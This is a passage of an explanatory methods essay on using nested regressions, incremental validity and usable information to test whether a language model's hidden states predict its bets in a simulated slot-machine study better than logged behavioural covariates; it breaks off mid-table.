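# Testing whether a language model's internal states predict its decisions better than its observable behaviour does

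## What the test compares

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a prompt calls for a decision, such as how much to bet in a game, the model writes its choice as text. An observer can try to predict that choice from circumstances such as the money remaining, the number of rounds played, whether the last bet won, and the instructions in the prompt. These are the decision's behavioural covariates, which anyone can record without examining the model's internal states.

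An observer can also examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer. A researcher who has the model's weights (the parameters fixed by training) can save the activations at the moment of decision. Activations often predict what a model will do. To test whether they predict it better than the log does, researchers fit one predictor on the covariates alone and another on the covariates and activations together, then compare how well the two predict decisions not used in the fitting.

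A major reason to run the comparison is that activations are harder to obtain than logs of a model's behaviour. Logs are easy to collect and exist for every model, including commercial ones that outsiders can reach only through an online interface. Recording activations requires the model's weights, hardware to run them on and room to store the results. Anyone who proposes to monitor a model by its internal states should be able to say what information they add to the logs.

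### The running example: a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six language models played a simulated slot machine. The model starts each game with $100 and chooses each round whether to bet or stop, until it stops or goes bankrupt. A bet wins with probability 30% and a win pays three times the stake, so each dollar bet returns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average. A player who only wants to keep the money should therefore stop at once.

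The game has two versions. Under fixed betting, every stake is $10. Under variable betting, the model may choose any whole number of dollars from $5 to $100, though the prompt offers only amounts up to the current balance. The prompt also shows the balance and the history of play, and it can include up to five extra passages: an invitation to set a target, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint that a hidden pattern may exist, the size of the payout, and the win rate. Including or omitting each passage gives 32 prompt conditions, and each model played 50 games under every condition in each version.

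The outcome to predict is the bet as a share of the balance. If bet_t is the stake in round t and balance_t is the money available just before it, then

r_t = bet_t / balance_t.

One of the sample prompts that Lee and colleagues print contains a short history, from which the ratios follow by division:

| Round | Balance before the bet | Bet | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | win | 0.100 |
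| 2 | $120 | $15 | loss | 0.125 |
| 3 | $105 | $20 | loss | 0.190 |
| 4 | $85 | $15 | loss | 0.176 |
| 5 | $70 | $15 | loss | 0.214 |

Between rounds 4 and 5, the stake stays at $15 but the ratio rises because the balance has fallen. The balance therefore partly predicts the ratio. Under fixed betting, the ratio is always $10 divided by the balance, so activations cannot improve the prediction. The test therefore focuses on decisions under variable betting. When analysing internal states in this game, Lee and colleagues use only the rounds in which the model bet, leaving out decisions to stop.

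One of the six players was Gemma-2-9B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. Four of the others were closed models, so the researchers could only log their behaviour.

### Hidden states, features and readouts

A language model of this type passes text through a stack of layers. The version of Gemma-2-9B that follows instructions has 42 layers, according to Google's *Gemma Scope* page. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token of the text. For example, when the model processes a prompt describing the game in the table with $55 remaining after four losses in a row, it produces one such list at layer 22 for the last token before the answer. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that the list has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model of the same family. The entries have no labels,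 and a researcher who reads them will usually learn nothing from them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that rewrites a hidden state in a form that people may find easier to read. It turns the list into a far longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few entries that are not:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Here h is the hidden state, b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction learned by the autoencoder, and each f is the strength of one SAE feature in this state. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. No one specifies the features in advance. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a large public collection of such autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models and described their features as "seemingly interpretable".

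The dictionary that Lee and colleagues applied to Gemma has 131,072 features. How many are active at once depends on how it was trained. For the autoencoders built on Gemma-2-9B in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), the target ranged from 20 active features per hidden state in the smallest dictionary to about 650 in the largest. Applying the dictionary to the hidden state of our gambler with $55 gives a strength for each feature, and almost all of these are zero. One of the active features may mark something a person could name, such as a run of losses.

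To turn either list into a prediction, a researcher needs a readout, also called a probe. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a probe as a simple function, typically linear, trained on a network's activations to predict something people can interpret. The usual choice for a numerical outcome is ridge regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It chooses the weights to make the squared errors small while also penalising large weights. Given the feature strengths for one decision, it outputs one number, such as 0.22, as the predicted ratio of bet to balance. Researchers keep the readout simple because a sufficiently elaborate one could do most of the computing itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

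### Scoring the predictions

The score for a numerical outcome is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

Suppose four bets have ratios of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and a readout predicts 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30. The mean ratio is 0.25, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.05. The squared prediction errors add up to 0.02, so R² is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. Despite its name, R² can be negative, which happens when the predictions do worse than the mean.

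Researchers fit the readout's weights on some of the decisions and compute R² only on the rest. A score on the training decisions would mean little, because a linear readout with more features than decisions and no regularization penalty can usually reproduce every training outcome exactly, including the noise, and still fail to predict decisions in a new game.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the sample. The researcher splits the data into, say, five parts called folds, fits the readout on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each fold has been held out once. The reported figure is usually the average of the five scores. Lee and colleagues follow this procedure with five folds.

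### Why a readout's score alone is not enough

A readout on Gemma's hidden states could predict the betting ratio with a respectable held-out R² even if those states contain no inner disposition to gamble. The prompt states the balance, so the hidden state very likely carries some trace of it. A readout that recovers the balance can predict a good part of the ratio by the arithmetic in the table above, but the game log already holds that number.

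The prompt condition creates the same difficulty. If the model bets more when the prompt tells it to maximise its reward, a readout can score well by detecting that instruction. Lee and colleagues name both the balance and the prompt condition as alternative explanations for their readout, and they ran separate controls for them.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that if the input to a network already contains a simple model of some aspect of the world, finding that model in the network's activations is no evidence that the network computed anything interesting. They call such a model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input yields the same thing. In one of their examples, the input consists of counts of which words occur near each other. These counts already contain a rough linear map of social and geographical facts, so a network that receives them will appear to contain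 the map whatever it does with them.

The nested comparison tests all the possible confounds in the logs together. One could instead check them one at a time, testing first whether the readout merely tracks the balance, then whether it tracks the prompt.

### Two models, one inside the other

Two statistical models are nested when the larger contains every predictor of the smaller plus at least one more. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compares two nested regressions, though there the hidden states supply the outcome, not the predictors. Both regressions predict how far apart a language model's hidden states for two numbers lie. The first uses only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the numbers lie on opposite sides of a boundary where the digit count changes, as between 99 and 100. The rise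 in R² from the first to the second, written ΔR², measures how much the boundary adds to the prediction beyond numerical distance.

For the slot machine, the smaller model is the baseline, which has only the behavioural covariates, and the larger is the full model. The test has four steps.

1. Log the covariates. For every bet, record the balance, the round number, the earlier results and the prompt condition, along with the ratio that the model went on to choose. Save the hidden state from the same moment.
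2. Fit the baseline model on the covariates and compute its held-out R².
3. Add the internal features to the same covariates, fit the full model on the same folds, and compute its held-out R².
4. Subtract. The gain is ΔR² = R²(full model) − R²(baseline model).

Any part of the outcome that the balance can predict and the baseline model has captured now counts towards both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Held-out data matter even more here than they did for a single readout. Adding predictors to an ordinary least-squares regression never worsens its fit to the training data, because the regression can give them a weight of zero. The gain on training data would therefore be zero or higher even if the new features were random noise. On held-out data, noise tends to worsen predictions, and the gain can be negative. Interpretability researchers call a closely related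 design conditional probing.

### Incremental validity

Psychologists worked out the logic of this comparison decades earlier, for tests given to people. If an employer or clinic already has easily collected information about a person, a new test that takes hours to administer may not be worth using, even if it predicts the outcome better than chance. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces this idea to the 1950s, when some specialists in mental measurement began to suggest that new tests for personnel decisions should improve on the best methods already available. Sechrest named the idea incremental validity in 1963. He required a test meant for practical use to improve on predictions from data that assessors collect easily and routinely, which included at least brief case histories, simple biographical data and brief interviews.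 He also suggested that it should improve on simpler and less expensive tests. Wiggins added in 1973 that a real gain can still be too small to justify the cost of testing.

The standard method, hierarchical regression, is a nested comparison in which researchers enter the easily obtained information first and then add the new test. In personnel selection, it has shown some substantial gains. Hunsley and Meyer cite a review in which tests of general mental ability correlated at 0.51 with job performance, and adding a sample of the candidate's work raised the correlation to 0.63. This increased R² from about 0.26 to about 0.40. Richer data do not always help, however. In a 1984 review, Garb found that clinicians' assessments did not improve when they had videotapes of an interview as well as its transcript.

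A worked example from the same article shows how far a measure's standalone score can differ from the gain it adds. Test A accounts for 15% of the variance in some outcome, test B for 20%, and the two together for 24%. If A is the game log and B is the hidden state, the hidden state is the better predictor, but it adds only 9 percentage points to the log. The other 11 of its 20 points, or 55% of what it predicts, were already available from the log. In the opposite order, the log would add 4 points. The measure that is routine and takes fewer resources goes first, and the other is judged by how much it adds.

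Westfall and Yarkoni's *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016) uses simulations to show that claims of incremental validity can have very high false-positive rates, in some cases close to 100%, when researchers ignore how unreliably they measured their variables. If the old measure captures its subject imperfectly, a new measure of the same thing will capture what the old one missed and appear to add information. A game log records the balance to the dollar, so ordinary measurement error is not a concern. But a baseline model can still use an accurate covariate badly. For a constant bet, the ratio of bet to balance varies as one over the balance, so a baseline that fits a straight line to this curve leaves a remainder that the hidden state can predict.

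Studies of language models have also found that internal states can predict well on their own but add little to a baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) predicted whether a model's answer was wrong, first from a baseline that combined the prompt, the answer and signals such as token probabilities, and then with hidden states added. In one task, two models had to recall identifiers from catalogues of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The score was AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

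For both models, the hidden states alone detected errors better in the identifier task than in the multiple-choice task. But their gains over the baseline were smaller in the identifier task, at 0.0016 and 0.0040, compared with 0.0289 and 0.0596 in the multiple-choice task. For one of the models, the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826, which left very little room for improvement.

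## What a gain over the baseline measures

In Li, Ma and Wang's error-detection experiments, the baseline already included the prompt and the model's answer. Adding hidden states still improved the prediction, by almost 0.06 in one case. This is odd because the model computes its hidden states from that same text, so they add no information in the strict information-theoretic sense.

### Why a hidden state adds nothing to the whole prompt

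Let X be the whole prompt, φ(X) the hidden state at its last token, and Y the decision. Entropy, written H(Y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits: a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has 0. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the prompt. The Shannon information that the hidden state adds to the prompt is the further reduction when that person also learns φ(X):

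I(Y; φ(X) | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, φ(X)).

This quantity is zero, for the following reasons.

1. The hidden state is a function of the prompt. In a model that reads from left to right, the state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains.
2. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling program then draws one with a fresh random number, which is independent of the prompt and of everything the model has computed from it.
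3. Anyone who has the prompt and the model's weights could therefore compute φ(X), and learning its value changes no probability: P(Y | X, φ(X)) = P(Y | X). The two entropies are equal and their difference is zero.

Suppose the gambler with $55 will bet $10 with probability 50%, $15 with probability 30% and $20 with probability 20%. A good readout might recover these percentages from the hidden state, but it cannot determine which bet will be sampled. The same holds if the bet takes several tokens to write, since the model samples all of them after the researcher has recorded the state. If the program always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, the prompt determines the bet, so there is no uncertainty left to reduce.

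The exception is text that the model has sampled but the log omits. Many models write out their reasoning, R, before they answer. From the same prompt, X, a model may write in one run that it should win back its losses and in another that it should leave with what it has. A hidden state recorded after the reasoning, φ(X, R), differs between these runs, so it can carry information about the bet beyond X. If the observer also logs the reasoning, the state again adds no information.

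In practice, the baseline rarely contains the whole prompt. It contains covariates that summarise the prompt, such as the balance and the round number. A gain can arise because this summary leaves something out or because the baseline's predictors fail to extract everything the covariates contain. In the slot machine task, an observer could rebuild the prompt word for word from a log of the prompt condition and the complete history, provided that nothing else in the prompt varies. A gain over that log would have to come from the predictors' limitations. A gain therefore always depends on the covariates and the family of predictors that the researcher chooses.

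### Usable information

Shannon information assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an intercepted encrypted message to show why this is a problem. The message has high Shannon information about the opponent's plans, because enough computation could decrypt it. But it is nearly useless to an analyst who cannot break the code, and becomes much more useful once decrypted.

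Their alternative is to name a set of permitted predictors, the predictive family V, and to measure how well the best of them can do. The result is called V-information, or usable information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended it to several inputs, which gives the quantity that the nested test estimates:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)).

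- Y is the decision and φ(X) the hidden state, as before.
- B is the baseline information, here the behavioural covariates.
- V is the family of predictors, for example all linear readouts. Each member returns a probability for every possible outcome.
- H_V(Y | B) is the lowest average log loss that a member of V can achieve when it predicts Y from B. The log loss of one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.
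- H_V(Y | B, φ(X)) is the lowest average log loss when the predictor receives the hidden state as well.

Suppose a model bets boldly in half of all rounds. Given only the log, the best predictor in V always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the option it considers more likely, and is right in 80% of rounds. Its average loss is 0.72 bits. Given the hidden state as well, it can assign a probability of 0.9 and be right in 90% of rounds, which lowers the average loss to 0.47 bits. The hidden state therefore adds 0.25 bits of usable information to the log.

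If V contains every possible function, the formula reduces to Shannon information, which is zero whenever B includes the whole prompt, by the proof above. With a narrower family, the value can be positive even then. This explains how hidden states could help Li, Ma and Wang: the model had already computed from the text some of what was needed to predict the outcome, and their baseline predictor could not compute it itself. A positive value can equally arise because the researcher entered a covariate in the wrong form. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative" for this kind of reason.

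Xu and colleagues require only that a predictor in V be able to ignore an input, as a linear readout can by giving it a weight of zero. The true value is therefore never negative, although an estimate on held-out data can be.

For numerical outcomes, conditional V-information is the familiar gain in R² in different units. Let each readout return a normal distribution centred on its prediction m, with the variance fixed at ½. The log loss for an actual outcome y, using natural logarithms, is then (y − m)² plus a constant. Minimising log loss is the same as minimising squared error, and the constant disappears in the subtraction:

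I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = MSE(B) − MSE(B, φ(X)) = Var(Y) × ΔR².

MSE is the mean squared error of the best readout for the inputs in brackets. Xu and colleagues proved the result for a single input and linear predictors, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) extended it to the case with a baseline. Dividing by the outcome's variance gives ΔR².

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues introduced the nested test to the study of language models under the name conditional probing. They wanted to know how much a model's layers reveal about properties of a word, such as its part of speech, beyond what the word's identity already gives away. A common practice at the time was to score two separate readouts and subtract:

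Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B).

Their own method gives the baseline to both readouts:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Perf is performance on held-out data, and the square brackets join two lists of numbers end to end. The 0 is a list of zeros in place of the hidden state. Training the second readout on B alone would also work.

The two formulas can give quite different answers. In the psychologists' example from the previous section, the hidden state's gain is 5 points (20 minus 15) under separate scoring and 9 under the nested test. The 4-point difference comes from information that the log contains and the hidden state lacks, which separate scoring subtracts from the hidden state's gain.

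Hewitt and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a representation encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself does not determine it. Suppose 90 words in a sample of 100 have one possible part of speech, and the other 10 can be a noun or a verb, as "love" can. A baseline readout given only the word gets the 90 right and guesses 5 of the other 10 correctly, for a total of 95. A readout given only the representation gets the 10 ambiguous words right and has to guess on the other 90. If 30 of those guesses are correct, its total is 40. Scored separately, the representation is 55 points below the baseline. A readout given both inputs can get all 100 right, including the 5 the baseline missed, so the nested test gives a gain of 5 points.

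They applied both methods to ELMo, a language model from 2018. It has an embedding layer, which assigns a vector to each word regardless of context, and two further layers that take the context into account. The embedding layer served as the baseline and the readouts were linear. The results, in bits of V-information, included these:

| Property | Layer 1, separate | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, separate | Layer 2, conditional |
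|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The usable information about part of speech falls by 0.04 bits from layer 1 to layer 2 under separate scoring but by only 0.02 bits under conditional probing, so half of the apparent loss was information that the embedding layer could have supplied. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above the embeddings, separate scoring suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the embeddings fades, while the rest persists much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers for sentiment or named entities.

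These experiments used the same arithmetic as the betting test, but their baseline was a layer of the model, and the outcome was a linguistic label instead of the model's own choice.

Garg recently applied the method with a baseline that describes the input, which is closer to a game log. One test case was Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players capture discs by flipping them to their own colour. The baseline recorded who had placed each disc, but not whether it had since been flipped. Adding the hidden state lowered the accuracy of linear readouts by 0.001 when they predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, but raised it by 0.180 when they predicted whether each disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

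A nonlinear readout of the hidden state predicted the colours with an accuracy of 0.89, against about 0.80 for the best baseline. The linear readout's gain of −0.001 therefore does not mean that the network lacks information about the colours, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description of the board into the other.

A gain also depends on how much improvement over the baseline is possible with the data. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies whose true effects varied by an unknown amount, then tried to read the studies' total precision from the hidden states. When the kind of data changed, the gain over a baseline of reported sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most that a linear readout of the full input could add to that baseline also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states supplied 95% of the available improvement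 both times, so the smaller gain was not evidence that the networks' internal representation had got much worse. Gains from different games, or from different prompts in one game, are hard to compare without some idea of this upper limit.

A test can also start with the internal states and then add the observable measure. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) started with readouts on hidden states, added the probability that the model gives to the sentence, which an observer can often obtain without the activations, and found no consistent improvement. This shows that the probability added little to the hidden states, but not how much the hidden states would add to the probability.

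### The objection from the data-processing inequality

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that if the aim is to measure Shannon information, looking for linguistic structure in a model's representations makes no sense. Their argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a variable can increase the information it carries about another one. Let S be a sentence, T a linguistic label, and BERT(S) the vectors that the language model BERT computes from the sentence. Then

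I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

Computing the vectors from the sentence cannot add information about the label, and neither can recovering the sentence from the vectors, so both contain exactly the same amount of information about the label. This argument requires different sentences to produce different vectors, which Pimentel and colleagues assumed. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of this for the type of model now used to generate most machine-written text. Under mild conditions, two different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last token, both before and after training. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, although rounding the states more coarsely could create one.

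Applied to a betting log B that someone could compute from the prompt, the same reasoning gives

I(Y; φ(X) | B) = I(Y; X | B).

The hidden state does not appear on the right-hand side. With unlimited predictors, the gain would therefore be the same for a trained network, a network with random weights, or a serial number assigned to each prompt. It would measure the information in the prompt that the log omits, and would not show how the model represents that information. Pimentel and colleagues reach the corresponding conclusion in their own field, that we learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the representations.

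Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but reply that the goal of probing is not to estimate Shannon information. An unlimited predictor might do equally well with a serial number or a hidden state, but a linear readout can do far more with the hidden state, and they want to measure that difference. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the computation makes existing information easier to use without creating any more.

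Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments support the reply. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot carry less information about part of speech than vectors that represent each word without its context. Yet BERT's measured gain over those vectors was negative in six of the eleven languages they tested, reaching −4.2% in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from finite data, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". They knew of no attempt at one, except possibly V-information.

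The reply seems right, but it makes every result depend on the choice of V, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately do not say which family of predictors is correct. A gain measured with ridge regression does not show what a more flexible predictor could have extracted from the same log. The objection still applies to anyone who takes a gain as proof that the hidden state contains something absent from the prompt.

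### Monitoring, encoding and causing

Researchers might use a gain over the baseline to argue that activations improve monitoring, that the model encodes, in an easily readable form, information the log lacks, or that this information causes the decision.

Monitoring requires the least evidence. The full model has to predict new decisions better than the baseline does, using the log the monitor would have in practice and predictors it could feasibly run. The reason the baseline falls short does not matter for this purpose, although if the cause is a poor regression, improving it will usually be easier than recording activations. Lee and colleagues interpret the readouts in their betting study in this limited sense, as "weak monitoring signals".

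To show that the model encodes something missing from the log, a researcher must also rule out a poorly specified baseline by giving it more flexible predictors and richer covariates and checking that the gain survives. Even then, the readout may be using different information from what the researcher meant to measure. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for traces of the paths that a language model had not taken in small worlds described in text. In one experiment, a readout could identify the path not taken by recognising the chosen option and eliminating it. After Sion redesigned the task so that the recorded representations of the options stayed identical while the right answer changed, accuracy was 0.521, compared with 0.5 for chance (p = 0.18). In an earlier test with a preregistered criterion, the readout on hidden states had scored 0.020, well below the 0.195 scored by a baseline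 using the text and the observed choice.

To support a causal claim, researchers have to change what the readout measures and see whether the decision changes. In one sense the hidden state does cause the decision, since the model computes its output probabilities from the final state at the last token. But a readout uses only one direction or a few features of a state with thousands of dimensions, and the rest of the network may not use them. The hidden state could contain a record of the model's recent losses that predicts its bets well but has no effect on them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the distinction between the information available in a representation and its causal use as well established. When Lee and colleagues pushed the hidden state along their readout's direction, the bets stayed the same.

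## Choosing the behavioural covariates

The claim that a model encodes something missing from the log depends on how well the baseline model uses the log. If a researcher leaves out the losing streak, or enters the balance in an unsuitable form, adding hidden states can improve prediction even when they contain nothing new. Most of the work in a nested test therefore goes into building the baseline model.

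### What the log should contain

A good starting point is every fact in the prompt that could affect the bet. In the sample prompt from the slot machine study, the gambler has $55 left after four losses in a row. Just before the sixth bet, a log could record the following:

| Covariate | Value |
|---|---|
| Balance | $55 |
| Round | 6 |
| Last result | loss |
| Current streak | 4 losses |
| Wins so far | 1 of 5 |
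| Highest balance so far | $120 |
| Last bet and its ratio | $15, 0.214 |
| Average ratio so far | 0.161 |
| Extra passages in the prompt | target, payout, win rate |

The covariates should include both the balance and its reciprocal, to allow for players who bet a constant amount. The $5 minimum stake also matters, because with $10 left even a cautious player who bets must stake at least half the balance.

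Evidence suggests that the other covariates matter too. In games played by LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, Lee and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.44 between the round number and the betting ratio under variable betting. Across all six models, a single loss raised the ratio by 58% on average and a single win raised it by 28%, with falls counted as zero. In a regression for Gemma and LLaMA together, inviting the model to set a target raised the ratio by an estimated 0.050, and instructing it to maximise the reward raised it by an estimated 0.056.

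The prompt condition can enter the baseline as five yes-or-no columns, one for each extra passage. This assumes that a passage has the same effect whatever else the prompt contains. Using 31 columns instead, one for every condition except a reference condition, allows each combination of passages to have its own average. Coarser coding can mislead, as the four models that Lee and colleagues analysed this way show. Prompts that stated both the payout and the win rate led to more bankruptcies than other prompts, but they also contained more passages on average. Among prompts with exactly three passages, the bankruptcy rate was 27.7% for those that stated both and 35.9% for the others.

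Other covariates can also interact. A losing streak might raise the bet sharply when the prompt has asked for a target and hardly at all otherwise. A linear baseline with separate columns for the streak and the target gives the streak the same effect with or without a target, so a hidden state that reflects the combination will improve the prediction. The researcher can add a column for the product of the two, or use a learner that finds interactions without one, such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

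### What to leave out

A covariate belongs in the baseline only if an observer could have logged it by the time the researcher saves the hidden state. This excludes the result of the bet, the number of rounds the game lasts in total, whether it ends in bankruptcy, and any explanation the model writes after the state is saved.

Some of these later facts restate the decision. Dividing the stake in dollars by the balance gives the outcome exactly. The researcher can also work out the stake from the next balance, since if the balance falls from $70 to $55, the model must have bet $15. Averages over a whole game have the same problem. If a game has two bets with an average ratio of 0.2, and the first ratio was 0.1, the second must be 0.3. Lee and colleagues use such an average, which they call betting aggression, to describe how boldly a model plays. It is a reasonable summary of behaviour but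 would be a bad covariate unless the researcher computes it from earlier rounds only.

Including a covariate of this kind pushes the baseline's R² towards 1 and the gain towards zero, whatever the hidden state contains. A suspiciously high baseline R² is therefore a reason to check for one.

### Earlier bets

Earlier bets are logged before the decision, so they are allowed under the cut-off. But they may reflect the same disposition that the researcher hopes to find in the hidden state, and including them can remove most of the improvement in prediction that the hidden state would otherwise provide.

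Suppose each game has a constant level of boldness, which accounts for half the variance in the betting ratio. The other half is noise, independent from round to round. The hidden state records the boldness perfectly, so the full model always has an R² of 0.5. The balance and the other circumstances have no effect. If the baseline contains the average of k earlier ratios, its R² is k / (2(k + 1)):

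| Earlier bets in the baseline | Baseline R² | Full R² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The hidden state is equally informative in every row, but an observer who has watched nine bets can already estimate the boldness well.

For monitoring, the baseline should include the earlier bets, since anyone running a monitor would have them. Leaving them out tests a different but legitimate question: whether the hidden state predicts the bet better than the current circumstances do. That test is weaker in this game because the prompt lists every earlier bet, so a hidden state could predict the next one simply by containing a copy of that list. Neither figure is enough on its own, so researchers should report the gain both with and without earlier bets.

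The baseline has to include the previous bet when the outcome is defined using that bet. Lee and colleagues also predict loss chasing, the relative rise in the ratio of bet to balance after a lost bet. If a model bets a share r of its balance, loses, and stakes the same number of dollars again, the ratio rises by r / (1 − r). In the sample game, this raises the ratio by 21% between rounds 4 and 5. Lee and colleagues recognise that this mechanical rise can occur and interpret the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. If the baseline omitted the previous ratio, some of this arithmetic would be left for the hidden state to predict.

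### A covariate in the wrong form

Suppose a model bets more when its balance is far from the starting $100, in either direction. Let x be the distance from $100 in steps of $20, and let the betting ratio be 0.10 + 0.05x²:

| Balance | x | x² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | −2 | 4 | 0.30 |
| $80 | −1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| $100 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| $120 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| $140 | 2 | 4 | 0.30 |

If the five balances are equally common, the best straight line through these points is flat. It always predicts the mean, 0.20, so a linear baseline that includes the balance has an R² of 0. If one direction in the hidden state encodes x², a linear readout of that state predicts every ratio perfectly. The gain is then 1, even though the balance completely determines the bet. Adding an x² column to the baseline reduces the gain to 0.

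Real cases are usually milder. If a model always bets $10 and its balance is equally often $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100, a linear regression of the fraction it bets on its balance has an R² of 0.81. Any hidden state that encodes the reciprocal of the balance can explain the remaining 0.19.

*Why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that controlling for something nearly always means adding a variable to a linear approximation. This is a particular problem here because a language model computes many nonlinear functions of its prompt, and some of them are likely to capture nonlinear relationships that a linear baseline misses.

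### An imperfect measure of the real cause

A baseline can also fail because its covariate is only a proxy for what drives the decision. Suppose a variable T explains 25% of the variance in the betting ratio. The log and the hidden state each measure T with a reliability of 0.8, so 80% of the variance in each measure comes from T and the rest is error. The two errors are independent of each other and of the bet.

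1. The log alone predicts 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.200 of the variance.
2. The two measures are equally good, so the best linear prediction gives them equal weight. Some of their errors cancel, and the reliability of their average is (2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.889.
3. The full model therefore predicts 0.889 × 0.25 = 0.222 of the variance.
4. The gain is 0.222 − 0.200 = 0.022.

The hidden state contains nothing relevant to the bet except T, which the log already measures. The gain of 0.022 is still real for a monitor, because the full model predicts better, but it does not show that the language model encodes a second cause.

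Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise in hot weather. The correlation between the two was 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, and it remained statistically significant. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, the correlation was still significant after controlling for the heat ratings.

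They also examined a case with the same values as the calculation above, in which two measures with reliabilities of 0.8 reflect a single cause that correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 observations, both measures were significant predictors more than 65% of the time, which would wrongly suggest two separate causes. More data makes this error more likely, because the spurious contribution stays the same size while the uncertainty around it shrinks. Reporting the effect size does not solve the problem either. In another example, with reliabilities of 0.4, the average estimate of a partial correlation was 0.22 when the true value was 0.01.

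A slot machine's log can have this problem even though it is exact, because an exact record of one quantity can be an imperfect measure of another. If the model responds to the dollars it has lost in the current streak and the log records only the number of losses, the count is a noisy proxy for the dollars. The solution is then to log the dollars, just as the thermometer replaced the heat ratings.

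Sometimes no one can log the driver directly. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that account for measurement error explicitly. When the reliability is unknown, they suggest repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. The table applies this idea to the example, keeping the hidden state's reliability at 0.8:

| Reliability of the log's measure | Baseline R² | Full R² | Spurious gain |
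|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.022 |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.206 | 0.106 |

A gain of 0.02 in such a setting means little unless the log measures the suspected driver with a reliability well above 0.8. A gain of 0.10 would be harder to attribute to measurement error, because the log's measure would have to be very unreliable to produce it.

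### Missing history

Suppose a model starts with $100 and bets $10 in each of its first three rounds, winning once and losing twice. A win adds $20 to its balance and a loss subtracts $10, so it has $100 again before round 4, whatever the order of the results. Suppose also that it bets 10% of its balance after a win, 20% after one loss and 30% after two losses in a row.

| Results | Balance before round 4 | Current streak | Next ratio |
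|---|---|---|---|
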